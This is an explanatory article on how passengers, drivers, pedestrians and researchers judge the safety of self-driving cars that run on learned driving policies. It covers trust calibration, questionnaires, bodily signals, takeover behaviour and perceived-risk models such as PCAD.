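# How people judge the safety and reliability of self-driving cars that run on learned policies

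## Learned driving policies and the people who judge them

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate and brake by itself for some or all of a trip. Its *driving policy* is the function that turns what the car senses into what it does next. Engineers used to write most of this function by hand as rules. The best-known systems on American roads in 2026 use a *learned policy*, which gets its behaviour from data or trial and error. Nobody can tell by reading such a policy whether it is safe, so people judge it by watching it, riding in it and hearing about it. Psychologists, roboticists and traffic-safety researchers study how people form these judgments and how well the judgments match the harm the cars cause.

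### How a car gets a policy from data

A policy is a function $\pi$ that maps an observation $o$ to an action $a$, written $a = \pi(o)$. The observation consists of camera images, the car's speed and its route, and on some cars, readings from radar and lidar (laser ranging). The action is either a steering angle and an acceleration, or a short path that a lower-level controller follows.

The older way to build $\pi$ was as a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual ones: perception finds the objects around the car, prediction forecasts where they will go, planning picks a path, and control moves the wheel and pedals. Engineers could debug or replace one module without touching the rest. But modular systems struggled with the "long tail" of rare situations, which is effectively endless, so no team can write a rule for each one. An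 *end-to-end network* replaces the chain with a single neural network, or several trained jointly, to turn raw sensor input into driving commands. The term refers to the system's structure. Developers choose how to train it separately, and they commonly use two methods one after the other.

They start with *imitation learning*. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a fleet records what human drivers saw and did, and a training program adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation is close to the human's action. The trained network copies habits that nobody wrote down, such as where to sit in a lane or how to merge politely. Nebot and Berrio Perez give this as a key reason such cars feel natural to ride in. It is also a reason to be cautious about that feeling, since a policy can learn a good driver's manner from common situations and still lack any competence in rare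 ones.

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two known weaknesses of imitation. The first is that errors compound. Suppose a network errs on one decision in a thousand while it follows the human's path, but never recovers after its first error, because the recordings contain no mistakes and so no corrections to learn from. If it recovered from each error immediately, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong decisions in 100. Without recovery, the average is about five, because every decision after the first error is also wrong. (For a small error rate $\epsilon$ and $T$ decisions, the average is roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$, so it grows with the square of the drive's length.) The second weakness is causal confusion, in which the network responds to something that accompanies the human's action but doesn't cause it. A network that brakes because cars in the next lane are slowing, and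 not because the light is red, would match the human in nearly every recording but run the light on an empty road.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy drives in a simulator, a reward function scores the outcomes, and training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to a higher total reward. Nebot and Berrio Perez list wider safety margins, smoothness and less need for human intervention as typical things to reward. This can make a policy better than the human drivers it copied, but only as far as the reward and the simulator are right. Qu and colleagues add that the policy has to crash to learn about crashes, usually over millions of simulated steps, and that a crash yields a low score without showing what the policy should have done. Their own system adds a *world model*, a network that predicts how the scene would unfold under several candidate manoeuvres, so that a planner can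 compare them before the car moves. This is also a learned policy in the broad sense. Its characteristic failure is to choose manoeuvres whose value the model overestimates, because the planner picks the prediction that looks best.

### Why nobody can check one state by state

When a car runs on hand-written rules, a reviewer can look for the lines of code that deal with crosswalks. In version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single network trained on millions of short videos, according to the 2024 release notes that Teslarati reproduced. The network consists of numbers, and there may be no particular group of them that deals with crosswalks.

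A reviewer cannot feed the network every possible observation and note each action, because there are too many. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, each only black or white, can take $2^{10000}$ forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Real cars have even more possible inputs, because they have several colour cameras and also use data from the last few seconds. Testers sample a great many situations, but a correct action on one image does not guarantee a correct action on a slightly different one.

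Developers know that learned policies are harder to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that writing human values into code proved very hard, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end network reaches a decision, and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the policy proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo has a commercial reason to distinguish itself from Tesla, but its engineering point is sound as far as it goes. The layer can block a bad path, but it does not make the policy readable, and by Waymo's own description it is itself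 partly AI.

### What is on the road in 2026

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the fullest account of a learned policy in commercial service. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another processes images and language together to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to generate paths for the car. Waymo first trains large versions of these models, which are too big to run in a vehicle, and then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. Reinforcement learning takes place in a simulator, with an automated "critic" that flags poor driving. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026.

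Tesla sells a learned policy to private owners under the name FSD (Supervised). Its release notes for May 2026, copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in the network's training. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions, including prepaid purchases, and states that the software needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service, with no human supervisor in six metropolitan areas and with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that unsupervised driving will come to customers' cars no earlier than the second quarter of 2027, and then only where the robotaxis already run. Nebot and Berrio Perez, writing in March 2026, reported that other carmakers,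 including Rivian and Mercedes-Benz with NVIDIA, had announced plans for supervised systems.

In supervised driving, a person in the driver's seat is responsible for the car, watches the road at all times and must take control when the car makes a mistake. In driverless service, nobody in the car has these duties, so the system must handle every situation by itself, even if all it can do is stop safely.

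The same brand name can refer to several driving policies, which complicates research on opinions of these cars. Tesla gives older cars a reduced version of the network in newer ones and updates the software over the air. Two owners who disagree about "FSD" may therefore have driven with different policies, and an owner's opinion may be based on software that the car no longer runs.

### Five kinds of observer

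An *observer* is anyone who judges the car's driving, and observers differ in what reaches them and in what they can do about it.

A passenger in a driverless car feels every stop and turn and can look out of the window, but cannot take the wheel. Many people now ride this way. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to regulators' data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

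A supervising driver feels the same motions as a passenger but must also watch the car and be ready to take over. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that "the driver is not a passenger". Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists the ways to take over, which include pressing the brake and steering. Each *takeover* also leaves the driver with less evidence about the car's reliability, because a driver who brakes early never learns whether the car would have braked.

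Pedestrians judge a self-driving car from the outside, by its speed, its distance and whether it seems to be slowing. They may have only a second or two, and they never agreed to take part. Drivers of other cars are in much the same position. Video raters, who are often paid, watch recorded clips. They can replay a clip and think about it, but they don't feel the car brake, face no risk, and see only the seconds a researcher chose. Members of the public who have never encountered a self-driving car rely on news and hearsay, and Nebot and Berrio Perez observe that incidents draw disproportionate attention compared with uneventful miles.

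A finding about one group therefore may not hold for another. The consequences of a wrong judgment also differ. A supervising driver who trusts the car too much and falls asleep removes a safeguard the system depends on, while a robotaxi passenger who does so removes none, because the system does not rely on passengers. A pedestrian who trusts the car too much may step into its path.

### Perceived safety, trust and reliance

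*Perceived safety* is how safe an observer feels or says the driving is, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. *Actual safety* is the rate and severity of harm the system causes or suffers over a stated amount of driving, and establishing it requires crash records. *Reliability* is how consistently the system drives correctly across the situations it meets.

*Trust* concerns how the car will behave in the future. The most widely used definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) narrows this to the subjective evaluation, by any road user, including pedestrians, of the vehicle's ability to drive safely. Trust and perceived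 safety usually rise and fall together, but not always. A passenger frightened by a sudden stop may trust the car more than before once they notice the child behind the parked van.

*Reliance* is what people do, such as riding in the car, looking away or declining to take control. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also shape behaviour. Drivers may switch on a system they do not much trust when they are tired, and confident drivers may leave a trusted system off because they enjoy driving. Walker and colleagues point out that researchers can observe reliance but can only infer trust.

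Lee and See also divide the information on which people base their trust into three kinds: *performance* (what the automation does), *process* (how it works), and *purpose* (why its designers built it). Observers of a learned policy have little information about process because the policy has no readable procedure. They have to rely on the driving itself and the maker's reputation, and much of the research on explanations and displays is an attempt to supply the missing information about process.

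People can trust an automated system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. *Overtrust* is trust above what the system's capability warrants. *Undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below that level. *Calibrated trust* matches the system's capability, so it varies with how reliable the system is. Other authors write of "appropriate" or "warranted" trust, and Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, treat these terms as closely related because each compares a belief about trustworthiness with actual trustworthiness.

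Experience helps people calibrate their trust only if it is varied. Walker and colleagues would measure it by the number of distinct situations a driver has met, not by miles, and they describe an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues that suggests why. Fifteen drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead, and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They forgot the system limits that they had read about but never encountered on the road.

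### Vary the policy and see whether trust follows

Trust is calibrated when it matches the car's capability, which Lee and See draw as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Calibration is hard to measure because the two are recorded in different units. Trust might be 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while capability is measured in crashes per million miles, and nobody knows which crash rate should correspond to a 4.2. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers more often assess calibration than quantify it.

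Lee and See also describe *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system produces only a small change in trust. Resolution can be measured without converting trust ratings into crash rates. An experimenter needs two policies, one known to drive more safely than the other, and observers who do not know which is which. If their trust tracks the system's capability, they should trust the safer policy clearly more.

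The same design can test anything meant to improve trust, such as a spoken explanation or a screen that shows the planned path. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Good policy | Bad policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Aid A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Aid B | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Without an aid, people barely distinguish the good policy from the bad one. Aid A raises both ratings by a full point and leaves the gap unchanged, so it only persuades people to trust both policies more, including the one that drives badly. Aid B calibrates trust by moving it in the direction the facts support. It raises trust in the good policy by 0.6 and lowers trust in the bad one by 0.9, which widens the gap to 1.7.

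Testing only the good policy would have made Aid A look better than Aid B, wrongly, because Aid A raised trust by 1.0 and Aid B by 0.6. Averaging over both policies would have been even more misleading. Mean trust is 3.9 without an aid and 3.75 with Aid B, so Aid B would have looked slightly harmful even though it works.

A wide gap in ratings shows that people can rank the two policies, not that they trust either one the right amount. Ratings of 6.8 and 5.1 have the same gap of 1.7, but both are far too high if neither policy is fit for the road. The experimenter also needs independent grounds for calling one policy better, and the worse policy has to be worse in a way that affects the risk of harm. If it only brakes more roughly, observers may tell the two apart by comfort and appear to be judging safety. Where only one policy is available, the experimenter can compare situations that it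 handles well with situations that it handles badly. That version may be more useful for a supervising driver, who has to know when to take over from this particular car.

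## How perceived safety and trust are measured

The result of comparing a good policy with a bad one depends on how the experimenter measures trust. Researchers question people after a ride, collect ratings during it, record signals from the body, or watch what people do. These methods can give different results for the same person on the same drive.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of them, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", express distrust. The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". To get one trust score, a researcher reverses the distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all 12.

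The popularity of Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire has little to do with how carefully they developed it. Experts who assessed it for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about robots, found that it met 6 of 13 standards of good practice (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). Jian and colleagues did not define trust, and they tested single words that they later turned into statements. The reviewers could not tell whether the team ever tested the statements.

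Later work gives more reason to use the questionnaire. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 270 people each read about one of three AI systems, one of them a self-driving car, that performed either well or badly. Trust in the car was 1.6 standard deviations higher among those who read the good version, a very large difference. So the questionnaire scores reflect how well the car performs when people know about its performance. But a passenger has to judge that from the driving rather than read about it, and the experiment did not test whether passengers can.

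Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA, 2019) measures several parts of trust separately. Its 19 statements cover the system's reliability ("The system works reliably"), how understandable it is ("I was able to understand why things happened"), its makers ("The developers are trustworthy"), familiarity with similar systems, the person's general readiness to trust automation, and trust itself. The first three roughly match Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, so a researcher can see which kind of information a person's trust is based on. TiA met 8 of the 13 standards in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), although Körber added two of the statements after finishing the analysis.

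The Trust in Automation (TiA) questionnaire can produce strange results. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) gave it to 31 people before and after two automated drives in a simulator. Average familiarity fell from 2.46 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, even though the participants had just experienced automated driving. The researchers suspect the drop came from how people interpreted the words "similar system".

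Other questionnaires include direct questions about safety. *Assessing Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars* (Hewitt, Politis and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Autonomous Vehicle Acceptance Model, whose 26 items include three on perceived safety: "I believe that using the vehicle would be dangerous", "I would feel safe while using the vehicle" and "I would trust the vehicle". People answer on a seven-point scale. In a survey of 187 Americans, answers to the three items were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.86). This shows that the items are consistent, but they may not measure safety alone, because the third is about trust. A passenger who was frightened but still trusted the car would give answers that partly cancel out. The respondents were also judging six short descriptions of hypothetical cars, not cars they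 had ridden in.

These questions suit people who might use the car. *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2023) presents a draft questionnaire that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can answer too, with items on feeling safer and on whether the car would detect them. The paper leaves validation of the questionnaire to future research.

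Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, argue that researchers should measure danger separately, because people seldom notice that they feel safe until they begin to feel unsafe. A person who reports little danger may simply not have thought about safety. Their scale has 12 questions, with six possible answers from "not at all" to "extremely", in four groups of three:

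- feelings, such as "How nervous would you feel?"
- physical vulnerability, such as "How likely was the robot to cause pain?"
- ominousness, such as "How menacing was the robot?"
- readiness, such as "How alert would you be?"

Molan and colleagues first tested 22 questions on 340 people online. Each person watched one of four videos, including one of a four-legged robot walking round a corner towards a person, and was asked to answer as if they were the person in the video. The answers fell into the four groups, but people who scored high on one usually scored high on the others, so the researchers treated perceived danger as one general quantity with four finer components. They kept the three strongest questions in each group and tested the shorter scale on 159 new people with new videos. The same structure fitted the answers better than either a single quantity or four separate ones. In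 two further experiments, the scale predicted people's judgements better than an older perceived-safety questionnaire did, and scores changed with the speed of a robot in the same room.

This is far more testing than Jian and colleagues reported, but all of it concerns robots. The scale would need separate validation for cars, where the readiness questions may not work well. A supervising driver should be alert however safe the car seems, so a high score could reflect a driver doing the job properly.

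A general score also hides differences between situations. Holthausen therefore developed a questionnaire about trust in one particular situation (*Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*). It suits experiments that have only one policy available and so compare situations.

### Ratings during the ride

People fill in questionnaires from memory, and their answers may cover ten minutes of driving. To find out which moment alarmed them, researchers collect ratings during the drive. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reviews devices for doing this. With one, people moved a slider to show how safe they felt while following another car in fog. Another measures how hard a person presses with a finger. In a simulator study, the peak force during critical events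 corresponded well to the risk people reported afterwards.

When another team compared continuous pressing with occasional prompts on a smartphone, the prompts gave more repeatable and less biased ratings, perhaps because it is hard to keep translating a feeling into pressure for minutes at a time. But the prompts don't capture what happens between them, so a researcher who wants to find the exact second when a passenger felt unsafe may still prefer continuous pressing.

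Van Elburg and colleagues had 32 people rate their comfort in a simulator by turning a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable). The simulator moved like a real car rounding a corner and stopping at a stop sign. It drove in a calm or a dynamic style, with or without a pedestrian crossing, and everyone experienced each combination twice. The researchers describe the consistency between the two runs as mostly reasonable to good. They removed inconsistent responses before averaging, so their average curves look tidier than the raw ratings.

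The knob picked up more than physical jolts. A crossing pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm driving style but roughly doubled the loss of comfort in the dynamic style, even though the car moved the same way up to the stop with or without the pedestrian. People seem to have reacted to what would happen if the braking failed. They also reacted to what the researchers said. Before the later runs, the researchers falsely warned participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant felt that the dynamic style had become more aggressive, and was surprised to learn that the run was the same as before.

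Bhalla and colleagues combined the two approaches. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 on a screen after each event or quiet stretch, ten times in the first drive and seven in the second, while the simulated car kept going. Throughout both drives, they squeezed a lever to show discomfort on a scale from 0 to 100. These tasks give participants more to do than ordinary passengers, and the prompts may start them thinking about trust.

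Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, describe an app that lets passengers rate their feelings with emoji instead of numbers. Passengers choose one of three faces for how pleasant they feel, how excited and how much in control. To validate the app, the researchers showed film clips to 11 people. Five rated the clips with the app and six with an established set of drawings. The two groups' ratings correlated at between 0.71 and 0.90. This is encouraging, but groups this small give only a rough estimate, and watching film clips is very different from riding in a car.

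### Bodily signals

Any rating can reflect what people think they ought to say. Physical responses are less deliberate. Sweating, for instance, changes how well the skin conducts electricity, and nobody can control that at will. But skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size respond to motion sickness and mental workload as well as fear. Facial expression looked promising because software might use it to tell one emotion from another.

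Van Elburg and colleagues tested this by filming their participants' faces. They analysed the condition that people had rated as most uncomfortable, in which the car drove dynamically and a pedestrian crossed. They excluded eight of the 32 participants, either because their ratings were inconsistent or because the facial-expression software could not read their faces reliably, for reasons that included glasses, looking down and skin tone. Fifteen of the remaining 24 kept a neutral expression throughout. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression and made up 0.19% of the software's total output, compared with 92% for neutral.

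The participants' faces showed very little. The software often mislabels fear as sadness or surprise, but the researchers compared its labels with the video and found no visible reactions that it had missed. The simulator may be part of the reason, since nobody was in danger and many participants said they enjoyed the experience. Real danger might produce more fearful faces, but developers who use a cabin camera to detect ordinary unease should expect to miss most of it.

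The same experiment gives modest support for skin conductance as a measure. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a network to predict the knob ratings and counted a prediction as correct if it came within one or two points. On test data, the network was right 63% of the time using the car's acceleration alone, 56% using skin conductance alone, and 65% using both. Skin conductance therefore added little to the predictions from acceleration. The researchers acknowledge that the test was also easy, because every participant felt the same few motions and those motions were in the training data.

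Schneider and colleagues measured bodily responses mostly outside the laboratory. They report eight studies with 144 participants, although the numbers for the separate studies add up to 143. Only 108 participants rode in an automated vehicle in real traffic, while 11 watched videos indoors, six rode a shuttle around a quiet campus and 18 rode bicycles. The vehicles were a small shuttle in a 30 km/h zone and a converted Audi in a 50 km/h zone, always with a safety operator on board, as German law requires.

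Brain and heart signals worked poorly as measures. On the campus shuttle, a model using signals from a four-electrode headband classified whether a passenger was looking at a tablet or the road with 84% accuracy. But accuracy was higher when the researchers left in the noise from blinks and other movements, so the model may have been detecting head movements more than brain activity. In the car, with ten passengers, brain signals correlated only slightly with what the vehicle did, and heart rate did not correlate significantly with either the vehicle's behavior or the passengers' feelings. Schneider and colleagues dropped both measures from their final design.

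Breathing was a better measure in the final study, in which 32 passengers rode through city traffic wearing a chest belt and using the emoji app. The researchers marked the ten places on the route where each passenger breathed fastest, then looked for places that several passengers shared. Most of these shared places were at junctions. Another was a lane change that took the car unusually close to the kerb, where six passengers had one of their peaks. App ratings clustered at similar places but slightly later, as expected if people breathe faster before they tap the screen.

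This is the most useful result of the eight studies, but the method finds ten peaks for every passenger, including one who was relaxed the whole way, and some of those peaks will coincide across passengers by chance. Talking also changes breathing. In the earlier car study, some shared peaks had no visible cause, and the researchers suspected that passengers had been chatting with the safety operator. They added a microphone for the final study. The first transcription software they tried transcribed speech that never occurred for more than half of the passengers, but a newer model did not. The best model for tracking head position from the camera footage was 97% accurate.

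Schneider and colleagues conclude that breathing, camera and voice measurements are reliable and practical in real rides. For camera and voice, the evidence mostly shows that the equipment can record where passengers look and what they say. The studies do not establish that either measurement reveals how safe passengers feel.

In the first study from the same project, 18 shuttle passengers saw a display of the vehicle's data and 18 did not. On questionnaires, those with the display gave higher ratings for ease of use, enjoyment and sense of control, but perceived safety and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. A researcher who had asked only whether people liked the ride might have inferred a gain in trust that the trust ratings did not support.

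### What people do

Drivers who trust the car they are supervising tend to look at the road less and take control later or not at all. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they checked the road. But in a car that needs supervision, less monitoring may be a sign of overtrust.

Takeovers are harder to interpret. An experiment in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this. Thirty drivers used a simulated car that kept its lane at 70 mph but could not steer around stopped vehicles. During the drive, they earned points for finding a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen and lost points for getting too close to a stopped vehicle. Each person drove once with no messages, once with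 a voice that said "Stopped vehicle ahead", and once with that warning plus either "Take control now" or "No action needed".

| Average per drive | No message | Warning only | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Time spent looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time before taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance from stopped vehicle when changing lane | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

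Drivers reported more trust and watched the road less when they got messages than when they got none. A warning alone had about the same effect on both as a warning with an instruction. With only the warning, drivers took control almost two seconds earlier and changed lanes about 45 metres further from the obstacle than when they also got an instruction. Neither takeover time nor lane-change distance differed significantly from the drive without messages. Heart rate and its variability did not change significantly.

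Petersen and colleagues interpret the longer wait as greater trust that the questionnaire failed to detect. The timing suggests that drivers may simply have been waiting for the voice instruction "Take control now", which came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared. Drivers took over after 9.9 seconds on average. Waiting for the instruction would show a kind of trust in the voice rather than in the car's driving.

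The "trust fall" test is meant to remove this ambiguity by leaving the decision entirely to the driver. It is named after the team exercise in which someone falls backwards and relies on colleagues to catch them. A driver first learns in a simulator what the car can do, and then faces a sudden danger. In the first trial, 42 people drove with either a highly capable system or one that handed control back more often. At the end, another vehicle cut in sharply in front of them. The experimenters had made a collision impossible, and the car would have avoided one by itself.

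Thirty of the 42 drivers intervened anyway. Afterwards, 17 drivers said they had expected the car to cope, but 15 of them had intervened. The other 25 said they had expected to have to take control, but ten of them had done nothing. More than half of the drivers had therefore acted against their stated expectation. Their answers may be unreliable because they were asked after they had seen what happened. A startled driver may also brake regardless of how much they trust the car. A questionnaire based on Jian and colleagues' items did no better at distinguishing the two systems. It found no significantly higher trust in the more capable one, although with 21 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

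Drivers' self-reports and behaviour can differ without either being wrong, because drivers may act on a reflex, an instruction or a points scheme. Researchers studying whether people will supervise a car properly should record their behaviour, and also ask them about it if the aim is to learn why they behave that way.

### Online video, simulator, hidden driver and real road

The same questionnaire can measure different things in different settings. Online video is cheap and lets hundreds of people judge the same event, so it also suits the 0-to-10 trajectory ratings that developers use to score policies. Results from video apply to how driving looks to an attentive viewer, and much less to how it feels to a passenger.

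In a simulator, researchers can repeat a near miss exactly and change one thing at a time. Some simulators reproduce motion, while others only show it on a screen, so their results on driving style may not agree. Participants also know that they cannot be hurt, so simulator results are better evidence for differences between conditions than for absolute levels. If people rate one driving style as less safe than another, that order may well carry over to the road, but the scores themselves may not. Reactions can also weaken with repetition. Of the people whose faces reacted in van Elburg and colleagues' experiment, only one reacted as strongly the second time.

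In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human driver controls the car while the participant believes it is driving itself. Researchers can observe how people respond to a car they think is automated, with real motion and in real traffic. Because a person is driving, the study cannot show how participants respond to the particular mistakes of a learned policy.

Rides in a real automated car are the most realistic test, but researchers cannot ethically stage serious danger, and passengers may never see the system fail. Ratings from such rides apply most directly to the same software on similar roads and, in Schneider and colleagues' studies, to cars with a safety operator inside, whose presence may have reassured passengers. Studies also often attract people who already like new technology, so Schneider and colleagues had participants rate 17 statements beforehand and used the ratings to group participants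 as rejecters, conservatives, pragmatists or enthusiasts.

A rating in any of these settings contains no information about actual safety unless the experimenter adds it. Van Elburg and colleagues' participants felt less comfortable when the car drove dynamically, and the time to collision with the pedestrian was shorter in that style. But the car stopped in time on every run in both styles, so the ratings cannot show whether a policy that drove dynamically every day would hit more people. The trust fall comes closer to testing whether drivers' trust is accurate, because its designers knew what each system could do and could compare the drivers' reactions with it. Nobody has that knowledge in advance on a public road, and even a perfectly repeatable trust score would not show whether the car deserved that trust.

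## What makes driving look or feel safe

Passengers in van Elburg and colleagues' simulator judged the car largely by its speed, distance and braking, which anyone on board can see or feel. Several research teams have tried to identify which features of motion affect such judgments, and some have written formulas that predict people's ratings from the motion alone.

### Two measures that can disagree

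Crashes are too rare to count in a short study, so engineers use *surrogate safety measures*, quantities computed from motion that stand in for crash risk. Two of the most common describe a car following another in the same lane. *Time headway* is how long the follower takes to reach the spot where the leader is now. *Time to collision* (TTC) is how long until the two cars touch if neither changes speed. With a gap of $\Delta x$, a follower's speed of $v_F$ and a leader's speed of $v_L$,

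$$\text{headway} = \frac{\Delta x}{v_F}, \qquad \text{TTC} = \frac{\Delta x}{v_F - v_L}.$$

If one car follows 15 metres behind another and both travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the headway is 15/30, or half a second. That is well below the one second or so that Del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2022), in *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, give as the usual threshold for danger. But because the speeds match, the gap never closes and the time to collision (TTC) is infinite.

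TTC is infinite because it is calculated as if the leader will keep its speed. Headway measures how much time the follower has to react if the leader brakes. If the leader brakes hard and the follower takes one second to react before braking equally hard, the follower travels 30 metres in that second but has a gap of only 15, so it crashes. The measures can also disagree the other way. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second, has a comfortable headway of two seconds but a TTC of only three.

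People in the car don't calculate either number, but they can see a cue related to time to collision (TTC). The inverse of TTC is roughly the rate at which the car ahead expands in the driver's view. A driver following at the same speed sees no expansion but may still feel uneasy 15 metres behind.

### A formula for perceived risk

He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, built a model called potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD) that can account for that unease. It is based on Fuller's theory that the feeling of risk follows the difficulty of the driving task, and it measures difficulty as the change in velocity that would take the car off a collision course.

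The PCAD model first checks whether two cars are on a collision course. Pilots know that another aircraft will hit them if its bearing stays the same as it gets closer. Cars have width, so PCAD compares the bearings of their corners. If the other car's left edge drifts left in the driver's view, its right edge drifts right, and the distance is shrinking, the two will collide unless one of them changes speed or direction.

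Next, the model finds the *safe velocity region*, which is every combination of speed and direction that the car could have at that moment without being on a collision course. The *velocity gap* is the distance from the car's present velocity, $v_s$, to the nearest velocity $v$ in that region, $V$:

$$\lVert v_g \rVert = \min_{v \in V} \lVert v - v_s \rVert.$$

Take a car doing 60 km/h, 50 metres behind one doing 30 km/h. Slowing to 30 km/h would remove the danger, and so would moving sideways fast enough to miss. If both cars are two metres wide, the smallest sufficient change is about 0.33 metres per second, almost all of it sideways. At a distance of 10 metres it is about 1.6. The velocity gap therefore grows as the cars converge, although the closing speed hasn't changed. (The calculation does not check whether the next lane is free.)

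So far PCAD has the same blind spot as TTC, because at matched speeds the velocity gap is zero. He, Happee and Wang fill it by replacing each car's real velocity with a *perceived* one:

$$v' = v + a\,t_a + v_I.$$

The term $a\,t_a$ is the car's acceleration multiplied by a short time, so a leader that has begun to brake already seems slower than it is. The "imaginary velocity" $v_I$ represents the possibility that the leader could brake suddenly or that the observer's own car could control its speed or steering imprecisely. The model assumes that people imagine the dangerous direction, so the two imaginary velocities point at each other. Their size comes from a bell curve whose width the researchers fit to the ratings. With these terms added, the velocity gap is above zero even when a car follows at the leader's speed.

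Finally, PCAD multiplies the gap by a factor for the car's own speed, since a faster crash does more harm:

$$R(t) = \lVert v_g(t) \rVert \left( \frac{\lVert v_s(t) \rVert}{v_{\text{ref}}} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $R$ is perceived risk, the gap is calculated from the perceived velocities, $v_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference such as the speed limit, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly speed affects $R$. The evidence for the speed factor comes almost entirely from crash research, not from the ratings. In one dataset the car's speed varied so little that a wide range of values for $\alpha$ fitted about equally well, and in the other the researchers set $\alpha$ to zero.

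### How well the formula predicts ratings

He, Happee and Wang fitted PCAD to two simulator datasets. In one, people supervised an automated car while another vehicle merged in front of it and braked. The 18 events differed in merging distance and in how hard the vehicle braked, and participants rated the risk of each from 0 to 10, giving 414 ratings. In the other, people were driving manually at 90 km/h when a stationary obstacle suddenly appeared somewhere ahead, and they gave 2,496 ratings.

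PCAD explained 90% of the variation in *average* ratings between events in both datasets. Without the imaginary velocities and the acceleration term, it explained 58% for merging and 81% for obstacles. Predicting one person's rating of one event is much harder. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on the 0–10 scale for PCAD and three earlier models.

| Model | Merging | Obstacles | Merging, using settings from obstacles | Obstacles, using settings from merging |
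|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 2.25 | 2.27 | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| Regression on gap and braking | 2.18 | 3.20 | 7.72 | 3.20 |
| Driving risk field | 2.58 | 2.17 | 5.14 | 3.19 |
| Probabilistic risk field | 2.76 | 3.34 | 4.86 | 3.48 |

The regression came from the merging experiment and the driving risk field from the obstacle experiment, and each is slightly more accurate than PCAD on the experiment it came from. PCAD's advantage is that it stays accurate when its settings come from the other experiment. The probabilistic risk field was originally an estimate of actual collision risk, so its larger errors may be a hint that people don't feel risk the way an engineer would calculate it. However, the obstacle experiment also left out the moving traffic that this model was designed for.

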